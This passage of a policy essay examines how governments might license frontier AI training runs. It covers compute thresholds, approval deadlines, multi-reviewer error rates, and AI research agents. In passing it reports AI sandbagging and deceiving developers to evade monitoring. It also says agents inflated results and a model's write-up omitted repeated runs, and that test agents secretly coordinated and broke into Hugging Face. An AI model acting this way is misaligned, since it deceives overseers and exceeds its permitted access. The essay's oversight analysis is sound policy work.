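2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Counting rule | Total for the small model |
|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, if it learns from text that the large model wrote earlier | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues, if the large model guides it during training | 5.2 × 10^24 |
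| Aguirre | About 3.05 × 10^26 |

The legal size of the same small model can thus vary by a factor of about 250. Erben and colleagues exclude text written earlier because other developers could reuse it and because an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the EU AI Act, which has a recital that lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

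Aguirre's total better indicates what the small model might be able to do, but his method is hard to apply to web text. An even stricter version would count all computation back to a fixed date, such as September 2021, unless the developer could prove that its data already existed then. Since so much recent text comes from chatbots, a university that trained a tiny model on new web pages could have to count the computation behind several frontier models. It would be more practical to count an earlier model's computation in full only when the developer had deliberately trained on its outputs.

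Combining models creates another loophole. If a developer merged ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one system of specialised parts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because combining them may add little ability. They concede that a developer could hide computation this way, and that regulators might later have to count all ten.

### Reasons to raise the limit, and to lower it

Officials will face pressure to raise any threshold as the number of large models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

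Erben and colleagues therefore advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, so the regulator could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch AI's projection is right, even that threshold will soon cover more models than they intended. Officials could also have reason to raise the threshold if they learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself. Cheaper chips are a weaker reason, because they make large runs more affordable without making the resulting models safer.

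The main reason to lower a threshold is that algorithmic progress makes models of the same size more capable. But a lower threshold would also cover smaller companies and universities, and regulators would have to supervise all of them.

These pressures conflict because a threshold can serve two purposes. A threshold meant to catch unfamiliar models should rise with the compute used in the largest runs, which the *International AI Safety Report* says has grown about fivefold a year. One meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the first would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, and the second would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 even at the slowest rate in the table.

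A law could use both. Runs above a high threshold that rose with the frontier would need approval, while those above a lower one would need only a short filing and a standard set of tests. The lower threshold couldn't keep falling forever. If it fell tenfold a year, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^22 in four years, and ten H100s can complete a run of that size in a month. By then the authority would have to rely on other protections, such as better computer security and controls on the materials for biological weapons.

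Under the FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. Congress, the regulator would review its thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Yet the bill also requires the regulator to set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If a new training method made models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous, the regulator could not cover them without a new law. The restriction protects small developers from regulation that gradually expands to cover them, but Congress could protect them by requiring published evidence and a board vote before any reduction.

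The EU's system is more flexible. The Commission can change its threshold in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so an outdated threshold does less harm. Aguirre would likewise let an international agency lower his cap to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove that their systems were safe.

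An automatic rule would need fewer decisions. Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, but warn that leading companies could then influence it by choosing what to disclose. For example, a company could raise the threshold by announcing an enormous run, freeing its smaller models from regulation.

In theory, officials could avoid updating the compute threshold by basing it on "effective compute", which multiplies the actual computation by the gain from better methods. Heim and Koessler advise against this for regulation. Researchers don't agree on how to measure the gain, and nobody can establish it for a new method until the model exists.

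### Tests as a second trigger

Tests of dangerous abilities can find the small models that a compute threshold misses, and they measure something closer to the danger itself. But Heim and Koessler point out that testers struggle to prove that an ability is absent, that small changes in a question's wording can alter the result, and that a developer can choose tests its model will fail. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

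*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers are divided over compute thresholds and suggests that a threshold based on both compute and test results might work better than one based on either alone. The effect would depend on how a law combined the two. If strict duties applied only to models that were both large and dangerous, the law would spare harmless large models but miss dangerous small ones. If either condition were enough, it would cover dangerous models of any size, but also harmless large ones.

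A licensing system should rely on training compute before a run and on test results afterwards. The authority can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it should require approval for any run above the high threshold. After testing, it could relax the conditions for a large model that had shown no dangerous abilities, as Heim and Koessler recommend. It would move a smaller model with alarming test results into the stricter tier.

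The authority would still have to decide which smaller models to test. It could not test them all, and waiting for evidence of harm would be too late for a model whose weights were already public. A compromise is to require tests for models above the lower threshold, and for any model below it that the developer distilled from a more powerful one or trained specifically for hacking or biology. These tests should happen before the developer's staff start using the model, because a small model is easy to copy and cheap to run.

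## Who would decide on an application, and by what test?

Most proposals leave the decision to a government office. They differ on what a developer would have to prove, whether private firms should check the proof, and what happens if the office misses its deadline. Only two, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill and MIRI's draft treaty, describe in any detail how officials would approve a run before it starts. S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act would set up reviews of finished models or the companies that make them, but parts of their procedures would also suit a training licence.

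### From filing to appeal

Suppose a developer needs a licence for the sample run described earlier, which takes 88 days and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It files its plan, and the office checks that nothing is missing. This check can determine when the office's deadline starts to run. S. 5616, which lapsed in the U.S. Congress in January 2025, would have given the office 90 days from the date it accepted the developer's notice, but set no deadline for accepting it. A busy office could have gained weeks by asking for one more document. A licensing law could give the office ten days to list everything missing, and start the clock after those ten days whether or not the office had replied.

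Under the 2024 model bill, as TheZvi describes it, officials would then score a training application on factors including the greatest abilities the developer intends the model to have, the developer's reasons for thinking those abilities safe, and whether it has a theory that predicts how they will develop. The developer would also need a plan for what to do if the theory proved wrong, up to a complete halt, and protection against the model escaping during training. Officials could also consider the applicant's reputation.

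TheZvi dislikes the scoring because a developer could assemble a very expensive project, collect as many points as it could, and still not know whether it would get a permit. The reputation factor would also let officials favour insiders or punish a company they disliked. Fixed minimum requirements would be fairer and probably safer, since good cybersecurity shouldn't make up for having no plan to stop the run.

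A randomly chosen panel of three officials would decide within 60 days, with help from private technical experts. It could approve the run, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. Conditions could include outside audits, staged attempts to break into the developer's systems, a limit on computation and compulsory insurance.

The most useful condition is that outside evaluators examine a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. In *AI Regulation*, Avin's flow chart for a national licensing system, the developer first trains a small version and sends it to outside evaluators. The developer then trains larger versions step by step, and the evaluators examine checkpoints along the way. If the model behaves in an unexpectedly risky way, development stops and the developer warns other researchers. Avin lists one danger that the chart doesn't address: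 a model could begin to deceive its developers between two steps without any earlier sign.

Checkpoints don't have to leave the chips idle. In the sample run, the office could approve only the first 10^26 FLOP, which would take 29 days. The developer would send a checkpoint on day 19, and the testers would have ten days to examine it while training continued. If they found nothing alarming, the office would approve the next stage before the first one ended.

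Officials need a way to stop a run when something goes wrong. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body pause a single run or a whole class of runs, which would help if several companies were using the same dangerous method. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. Congress, has the most carefully written procedure for an emergency halt. The Commerce Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too close to wait. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

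The order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't escape it by distilling the model into another. Breaking the order could cost the developer $10 million a day. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would normally stay in force during the case.

A training licence could adopt most of this, but the Act's trigger is too narrow. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which would be hard to show halfway through a run, when nobody has used the model yet. Under a licence, it should be enough to meet the trigger that the developer departed from its approved plan or that the model reached the test score at which the developer had promised to stop.

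Appeals usually protect the applicant. Under S. 5616, only a refused developer could have used the second review and the appeal described earlier, and the office would have had to give the second review priority. Under the 2024 bill, appeals would go to a board, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. TheZvi thinks this is backwards. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, whereas in licensing the worse mistake is approving a dangerous model. One remedy is to allow appeals against approvals as well as refusals. Jules Robins, a reader whom TheZvi quotes, praised the 2024 bill for letting a second official at the agency contest the head's decision if it wasn't cautious enough.

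### When the office misses its deadline

| Scheme | Who decides | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | An office in the Commerce Department, before release | 90 days | The developer may release the model |
| OpenAI's 2026 blueprint | The developer, after a government evaluation | For Congress to set | The developer may release the model |
| 2024 model bill | A panel of three officials, before training | 60 days | The developer apparently keeps waiting, since it still needs a permit |
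| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, before training | None | The run can't start |

Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI lacked the staff or hardware to finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the review would then be weakest when the testers were busiest. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension, or funding that keeps up with the number of evaluations.

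Treating silence as refusal can delay runs for lack of staff time. Suppose developers submit 30 applications a year and the office can finish 20. Ten runs a year would start without a proper review if silence counted as approval, whereas counting it as refusal would leave those ten waiting, and after two years the backlog would equal a full year's work. It would also let the office block a run without giving reasons. A company can ask a federal court to end an unreasonable delay, but the court would usually order the office to decide, not to approve, and the case could easily last longer than the run.

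The rule also affects how developers behave. If silence means approval, a developer gains by waiting until shortly before a busy period and then sending the office more documents than it can review, but if silence means refusal, it gains by filing early and answering questions quickly.

A sensible law would use both rules. A licensed developer could start a routine run if the office didn't object within 30 days. For a run well beyond anything the developer had done before, the application would be refused if the office didn't respond in time, but the office could extend its deadline only once and would have to explain any further delay to the legislature. This would work only if the office had enough staff. Khan expects the shortage of experts to be a tighter limit than computing power, because companies can pay them far more.

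### What a developer can show before training

Before the run, the developer can show officials its previous model, the results of smaller models trained with the same methods, how its cluster is secured, and its plan for stopping the run. The smaller models are the closest thing to a direct test of the planned one. If a developer has trained versions with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, it can extend the trend to 3 × 10^26. But that is 30 times the compute of the largest version it has tested, and some abilities appear quite suddenly as compute increases.

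Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having inspectors check whether the code uses only methods on the treaty's approved list. This question is simpler, and inspectors could answer it with reasonable confidence before the run. But they would not know what the model would be able to do, and a developer with a safer new method would have to wait for the treaty's technical body to add it to the list.

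Another approach is to assess the precautions around the model. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish several arguments a developer could make that an AI system is safe. One is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. Another is that outside controls would prevent it from doing so. Before training, the first argument rests on a forecast, but inspectors can check much of the second, including whether the cluster is cut off from the internet, who can copy the weights, and whether the staff have practised an emergency shutdown. The initial approval should therefore depend mainly on the controls, and later approvals on tests of the checkpoints.

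### How safe is safe enough?

An absolute risk limit is the strictest of the main tests and the hardest to apply to AI. The developer would have to show that the chance of a given harm was below a fixed number. In 1986, American nuclear regulators adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people living near a power plant face from all other accidents. Engineers can at least attempt this calculation, because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has such records for frontier models, so two honest experts could give figures that differ a thousandfold.

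S. 5616 would instead have had its office measure how much a new model added to someone's ability to create a biological, cyber or similar threat, compared with what they could do without any model covered by the bill. This is easier to test, since researchers can give a model to some volunteers and not to others. Because the baseline excluded all covered models, a company couldn't have defended a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's was just as bad.

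With a safety case, the developer argues that its training run is safe, and officials look for flaws in the argument. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since an inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The approach suits a new technology because officials don't have to know in advance which precautions will work. But it also rewards persuasive writing. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI safety case would need reviewers with the time and skill to look for reasons to reject it.

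Under the FRONTIER Act, the test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Private verifiers would use this test to judge the safeguards of the very largest developers, so it wouldn't be a condition for starting a training run. A licensing law could adopt the same test.

Suppose a model will bring $200 billion in benefits over five years and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the expected loss is

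0.01 × 1,000,000 × $13 million = $130 billion.

The model passes, although it would fail any absolute limit that a nuclear regulator would accept. The company and its customers would receive most of the $200 billion, while people who never used the model would share the risk.

The result also depends on the alternative to going ahead now. If six more months of safety work would remove the danger, going ahead now gains only six months of benefits, or about $20 billion, and the model fails the test by a wide margin. The Act's definition doesn't specify which comparison to make. A developer would naturally choose the one that shows larger benefits, and officials might find it hard to argue because the developer would know most about those benefits.

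Before training, Avin's flow chart sorts runs only by risk and bans the most dangerous. The question of benefits comes near the end, after experts have attacked the finished model and members of the public have seen what it can do. This order seems right. A licensing office could require a safety case with fixed minimum precautions before the run, and weigh benefits only when deciding whether to release a model that had passed its safety tests.

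### Officials, auditors or both

A government office can use secret information about weapons and foreign spies, and it answers to elected politicians. S. 5616 required agencies responsible for nuclear weapons, intelligence, health and cybersecurity, among others, to lend the office staff for at least a year. It also let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on pay. The office's authorised budget was only $50 million, whereas Khan reports that a 2026 House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI.

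The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private verifiers licensed by the government. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain which tests and methods it would use. It would lose the licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored the advice.

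The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether this was enough. The verifier couldn't itself stop a run or a release, but it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

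This arrangement has some weak points. Each developer would choose and hire its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct. This protection may be necessary, since no small firm could insure itself against a disaster on that scale, but it leaves the loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work. The duty to be assessed would also not begin until a year after the government had licensed a verifier with room for a client, so it would never begin if no firm qualified.

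Khan finds that there is not yet a meaningful pool of qualified auditors. Private auditors make most sense when there are too many companies for officials to assess, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers. The government could probably assess them itself sooner than it could build an industry of certified auditors.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) combines private auditing with government review in its deployment permits. Private auditors would first certify the developer's safeguards. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. The same arrangement would suit a training licence, with auditors doing most of the checking and an official remaining responsible for the decision. The arrangement would work better if the office assigned the auditor and the developer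 only paid the fee.

AI companies disagree about how much power officials should have. Khan notes that OpenAI proposed an evaluator that couldn't block a release, and that eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

### When several parties must agree

Under multi-party approval, a run may begin only when two or more independent parties consent. Article IV(2)(b) of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the clearest example. Inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be at the training site and approve the run in writing. Either side could refuse or demand changes.

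The article sets no deadline for inspectors to decide and doesn't require them to give reasons. A Chinese inspector could therefore block an American company's run to help a Chinese competitor, and an American inspector could do the same in return. Scher and colleagues can accept this risk because they want few large runs to happen. A national law meant to let most runs proceed would need deadlines and written reasons.

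Requiring more approvals catches more dangerous runs but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly passes a dangerous run 20% of the time and wrongly refuses a safe one 10% of the time, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If three of them must all agree, the share of dangerous runs that pass is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

A safe run needs all three to approve it, so the share of safe runs that they block is

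1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271, or about 27%.

| Rule | Dangerous runs that pass | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Whether to require unanimous approval depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If 5 out of 100 proposed runs are dangerous, replacing one reviewer with three who must all approve stops about one more dangerous run and blocks about 16 more safe ones. Blocking that many safe runs is justified if the dangerous run could kill thousands of people, but not if it would only produce a chatbot that embarrasses its developer, so the unanimity rule belongs in the highest tier.

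These figures are too optimistic because real reviewers share mistakes. They read the same filing, use the same tests and often trained at the same universities or companies. Suppose that in one dangerous run out of ten, nothing in the filing hints at the danger, so every reviewer passes it. To keep each reviewer's overall error rate at 20%, let each wrongly pass 11.1% of the remaining dangerous runs. The share that gets past all three is now

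0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111^3 ≈ 0.101, or about 10%.

This is more than twelve times the original figure, even though no reviewer has become less accurate. Adding a fourth or a tenth reviewer would hardly help, because the share cannot fall below 10%. Shared errors make the group more like a single reviewer, so they also reduce the number of safe runs blocked. If 5% of safe runs look alarming to everyone, and each reviewer's error rate stays at 10%, the three would block about 19% of safe runs instead of 27%.

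Giving the reviewers different evidence is better than adding more reviewers. One could inspect the code and data, another could train a small copy of the model, and a third could try to break into the cluster. American and Chinese inspectors would have different loyalties, so neither would want to overlook a danger in the other country's project. But if they both examined only the code, they could both miss the same danger.

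Appeals can undo much of the benefit of having several reviewers. Suppose a panel of three decides by majority and passes 10.4% of dangerous runs. If a refused developer can go to a second panel that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, the share of dangerous runs that eventually pass is

1 − 0.896^2 ≈ 0.197, or about 20%.

This is almost exactly what a single reviewer would have let through. TheZvi's complaint about repeated chances is therefore justified when a new panel reviews an unchanged application. An appeal does less damage if the developer must first change the plan or identify a specific error in the first decision.

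### How other fields approve dangerous work

American biologists have worked under a tiered system since 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The guidelines apply to institutions that receive NIH money for such work. They classify experiments before they begin, mostly by the organism, the gene and what the researcher plans to do with them.

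The NIH guidelines, as revised in 2024, exempt many low-risk experiments. For another class, the researcher notifies a local biosafety committee when the work starts. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval first. A few, such as those that clone genes for extremely potent toxins, also need approval from NIH staff. The NIH director must personally approve certain experiments that would make a microbe resistant to a drug doctors need to control it. The local committee must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. Many committees meet about once a month, so approval commonly takes several weeks.

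The original guidelines were much stricter and banned some experiments. The NIH began to relax them in 1978 as researchers gained experience without the feared accidents. Regulators could likewise loosen tiered AI rules if large runs proved harmless. But biologists could usually judge a planned experiment from what they knew about the organism, whereas an AI developer can't look up the properties of a model it hasn't trained. Local committees would be a poor choice for frontier AI, because most of their members work for the institution that wants to do the research.

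Drug regulators work faster. In the 30-day review of new drug trials described earlier, a trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't object, but an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also actively approve it. The system therefore combines the two kinds of default. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found that the FDA's drug centre had put about 9% of one year's applications on hold. Once a company has answered all the objections that led to a hold, the FDA has another 30 days to respond.

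The FDA can stop a first trial if it exposes volunteers to an unreasonable risk, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. An AI law should copy the second ground. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from knowing very little about its own model. The FDA can decide within 30 days partly because companies have already tested the drug on animals, and because first trials usually start with low doses in a small number of people. An AI office would need the nearest equivalents, small models and staged runs, before it could responsibly promise an answer in the same time.

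Nuclear licensing shows how slow a thorough review can become. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, much as an AI developer might need one licence to train a model and another to release it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks that the application is complete, then its staff review safety and environmental effects. An independent expert committee advises the commission, which also holds a hearing. The test is whether there is reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety.

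A newer procedure combines the two permissions. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence for two reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Four years may be tolerable for a plant that will run for 60, but an AI model would be obsolete long before its licence arrived. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, which would still be far too long for a training run. The useful part of the nuclear procedure is the independent expert committee, which could review the largest runs within a fixed number of weeks.

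### Why rivals shouldn't approve each other

If a frontier developer needed its competitors' consent for a training run, their strong motive to find faults would lead them to refuse safe runs. They would also learn when the developer planned to release its next model and roughly how good it would be. The argument for requiring their consent is that they employ most of the people best able to judge the run, and that the same motive would help expose real faults.

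American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding prevented cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private safety organisation's meeting to vote against approving plastic conduit. The Court held that they weren't immune from an antitrust claim merely because governments often adopted the organisation's safety code as law.

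A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may test how far these rules reach into AI safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California and asked to represent other paying customers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow AI development. That day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

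The case may be hard to win, because several executives agreeing with an essay isn't obviously the same as making a deal. A system that let each company veto the others' runs would be much easier to challenge, since the agreement would be in writing. Amodei had seen the problem and asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between the companies.

The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. This leaves a lawful way to use the rivals' knowledge. A licensing office could remove trade secrets from an application, invite written technical objections from other developers, and then make its own decision. It could also hire engineers from those companies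 if the engineers had cut their financial ties and had no say over applications from their former employers or those employers' closest competitors. To give the companies a vote, Congress would need to write an explicit antitrust exemption and give a public official the power to overrule them.

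## How would the rules reach AI agents and AI systems that do AI research?

A licence for individual training runs would miss much of what makes AI agents and AI research systems dangerous. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. It gets much of its power after training, from the tools and permissions people give it and the number of copies they run. An agent that does AI research can do its most important work inside the company before any release, using experiments too small to reach a compute threshold. The best remedy is probably to license a developer's internal use of its strongest models and to limit how much computation those models may direct.

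### What a training filing leaves out

If two companies use the same model, an official couldn't tell their uses apart by reading the developer's single training plan. One company might have the model draft letters that an employee checks, while the other gives it administrator passwords, a payment card and permission to start more copies of itself.

The number of copies can be very large. A model with one trillion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it writes, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second needs about 10^14 FLOP per second. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models. If an H100 averages 10% of its peak rate, each copy needs about one chip, and the 100,000-chip cluster in the sample filing could run 100,000 copies as soon as training ended. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model would allow about a million copies.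 Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion agents worldwide in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models.

Many agents acting together can also do things their developer didn't plan for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated in August and found that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that hundreds had joined the attack. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) called the scale and sophistication shocking even by the standards of AI safety research. A filing for the original training run would not have shown how many agents would take the test or which networks they could reach.

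### A thousand small experiments

Now suppose that a developer's agents launch 1,000 training experiments of 10^23 FLOP each, to find better ways of training models. The total is

1,000 × 10^23 = 10^26 FLOP.

If AI agents trained 1,000 separate models using 10^23 FLOP each, they would keep 100,000 H100s busy for 29 days, the same as the single large run described earlier. Each experiment would use a thousandth of a 10^26 limit and a hundredth of the EU's threshold. The FRONTIER Act adds later training to a model's total, but this wouldn't help because each experiment trains a different model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover every experiment, since it requires approval from 10^22 FLOP, but its inspectors would have to read 1,000 applications.

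The experiments may be harmless in themselves, because a thousand small models don't add up to one large model, but what the developer learns from them could be dangerous. If it finds methods that cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold, it can train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit, that is as capable as one that used to need 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Counting the agents' own computation wouldn't help much. If 1,000 agents each used the trillion-parameter model to write 50 tokens a second for all 29 days, they would use about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.25% of what the experiments used. Even if reading took ten times as much computation as writing, the agents would add less than 3% to the total.

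### How much research agents can do

The example assumes that agents can run a useful research programme, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at Epoch AI, describes the most direct test. They asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The comparison was a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

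Neither model came close to matching the human technique. Sol's method achieved 35% of that technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for its slower training, and it seemed to copy earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models also failed to match the human technique, even though they had probably seen the paper describing it in their training data. This suggests that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

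Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. A regulator should therefore require developers to keep the raw records of an agent's experiments, instead of accepting the agent's own account.

This was a test of a single technique on a small budget, and large companies can give their agents much larger ones. On H100s at 40% of their peak rate, 3,000 hours would come to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the lowest threshold in any of the main proposals. If a future agent succeeds at a task of this size, no rule based on computation will cover its work.

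Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. In a post on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers say the agents lacked creativity and judgment, which they think more targeted training might overcome. They add that progress could then run into other limits, such as chip supply or the time needed to collect real-world data.

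Agents can still speed up research that people direct. METR studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

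Other companies' accounts differ. OpenAI told Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as its staff used coding agents more and had more computing power. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International.

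These findings suggest that agents can already make a research team considerably faster, though they can't yet replace one. A law that covered only fully automated research would therefore start to apply too late.

### Counting related runs together

The simplest fix is to count related training runs as one. American banks do something similar with cash. They must report transactions above $10,000, adding together all those they know a customer made on the same day, and it is a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report.

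Officials would need a record of who or what started each training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a suitable log. Each research job would have an entry listing its code, data, chip hours and owner. The entry would also link to the agent that started the job and to any jobs and agents that the job started. An auditor could then, for example, trace 1,000 experiments back to one plan.

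However, almost everything in an AI laboratory is related to everything else. A developer with a million H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. If the law added up all its experiments, the developer would need a new licence about twice a week. A narrower rule could add up only runs that came from the same plan, took place within 90 days, and were used to choose methods for the same future model. This would cover the example, but a developer could write ten plans instead of one, and officials would have to prove that the plans belonged together.

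### Licensing the research programme

Alternatively, the developer could apply once for the whole programme. The application would state what the agents were trying to discover, how much computation they could use and what would make the developer stop them. Officials wouldn't have to decide which runs were related, because everything the agents did would count against the same budget.

A budget can also limit the pace of research across a whole company. Dean and Larsen would have developers disclose every two weeks how they divided their computation, and have an outside auditor check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computation on research that makes models more capable and 19% on serving customers. They would then move much of the research share to serving customers and safety work. In their post introducing the plan, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting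 in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly accelerate it.

The weak point is the definition of capabilities research. A project to make agents follow instructions more reliably could count as safety, product development or capabilities research, and a developer under a cap would have an incentive to avoid the last label. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely. They would include any work that also improves capabilities, and have developers publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classified as outside the category. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be good enough for a cap of 15% or 20%, but nobody has yet tried this approach against a company determined to cheat.

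### Licensing internal use

A third approach controls the model that does the research, whatever the size of its experiments. If the agents that launched the 1,000 runs were copies of a frontier model, the developer would need permission before using it to do that research.

The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to explain how they decide on internal use of their models. But the bill requires only a procedure for deciding, so a developer could follow its procedure and approve a model and start using it on the day training ended. The bill does include a relevant duty in its list of critical safety incidents, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

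*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a frontier model or to use it internally, and would let the government block the training or the use. It also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, before people lose the ability to follow it.

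Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time. During the wait, the company can still use its older models for research. If a developer finished a much better model every 60 days, its researchers would be limited to an older model about a quarter of the time under a 14-day wait and all of the time under a 60-day wait.

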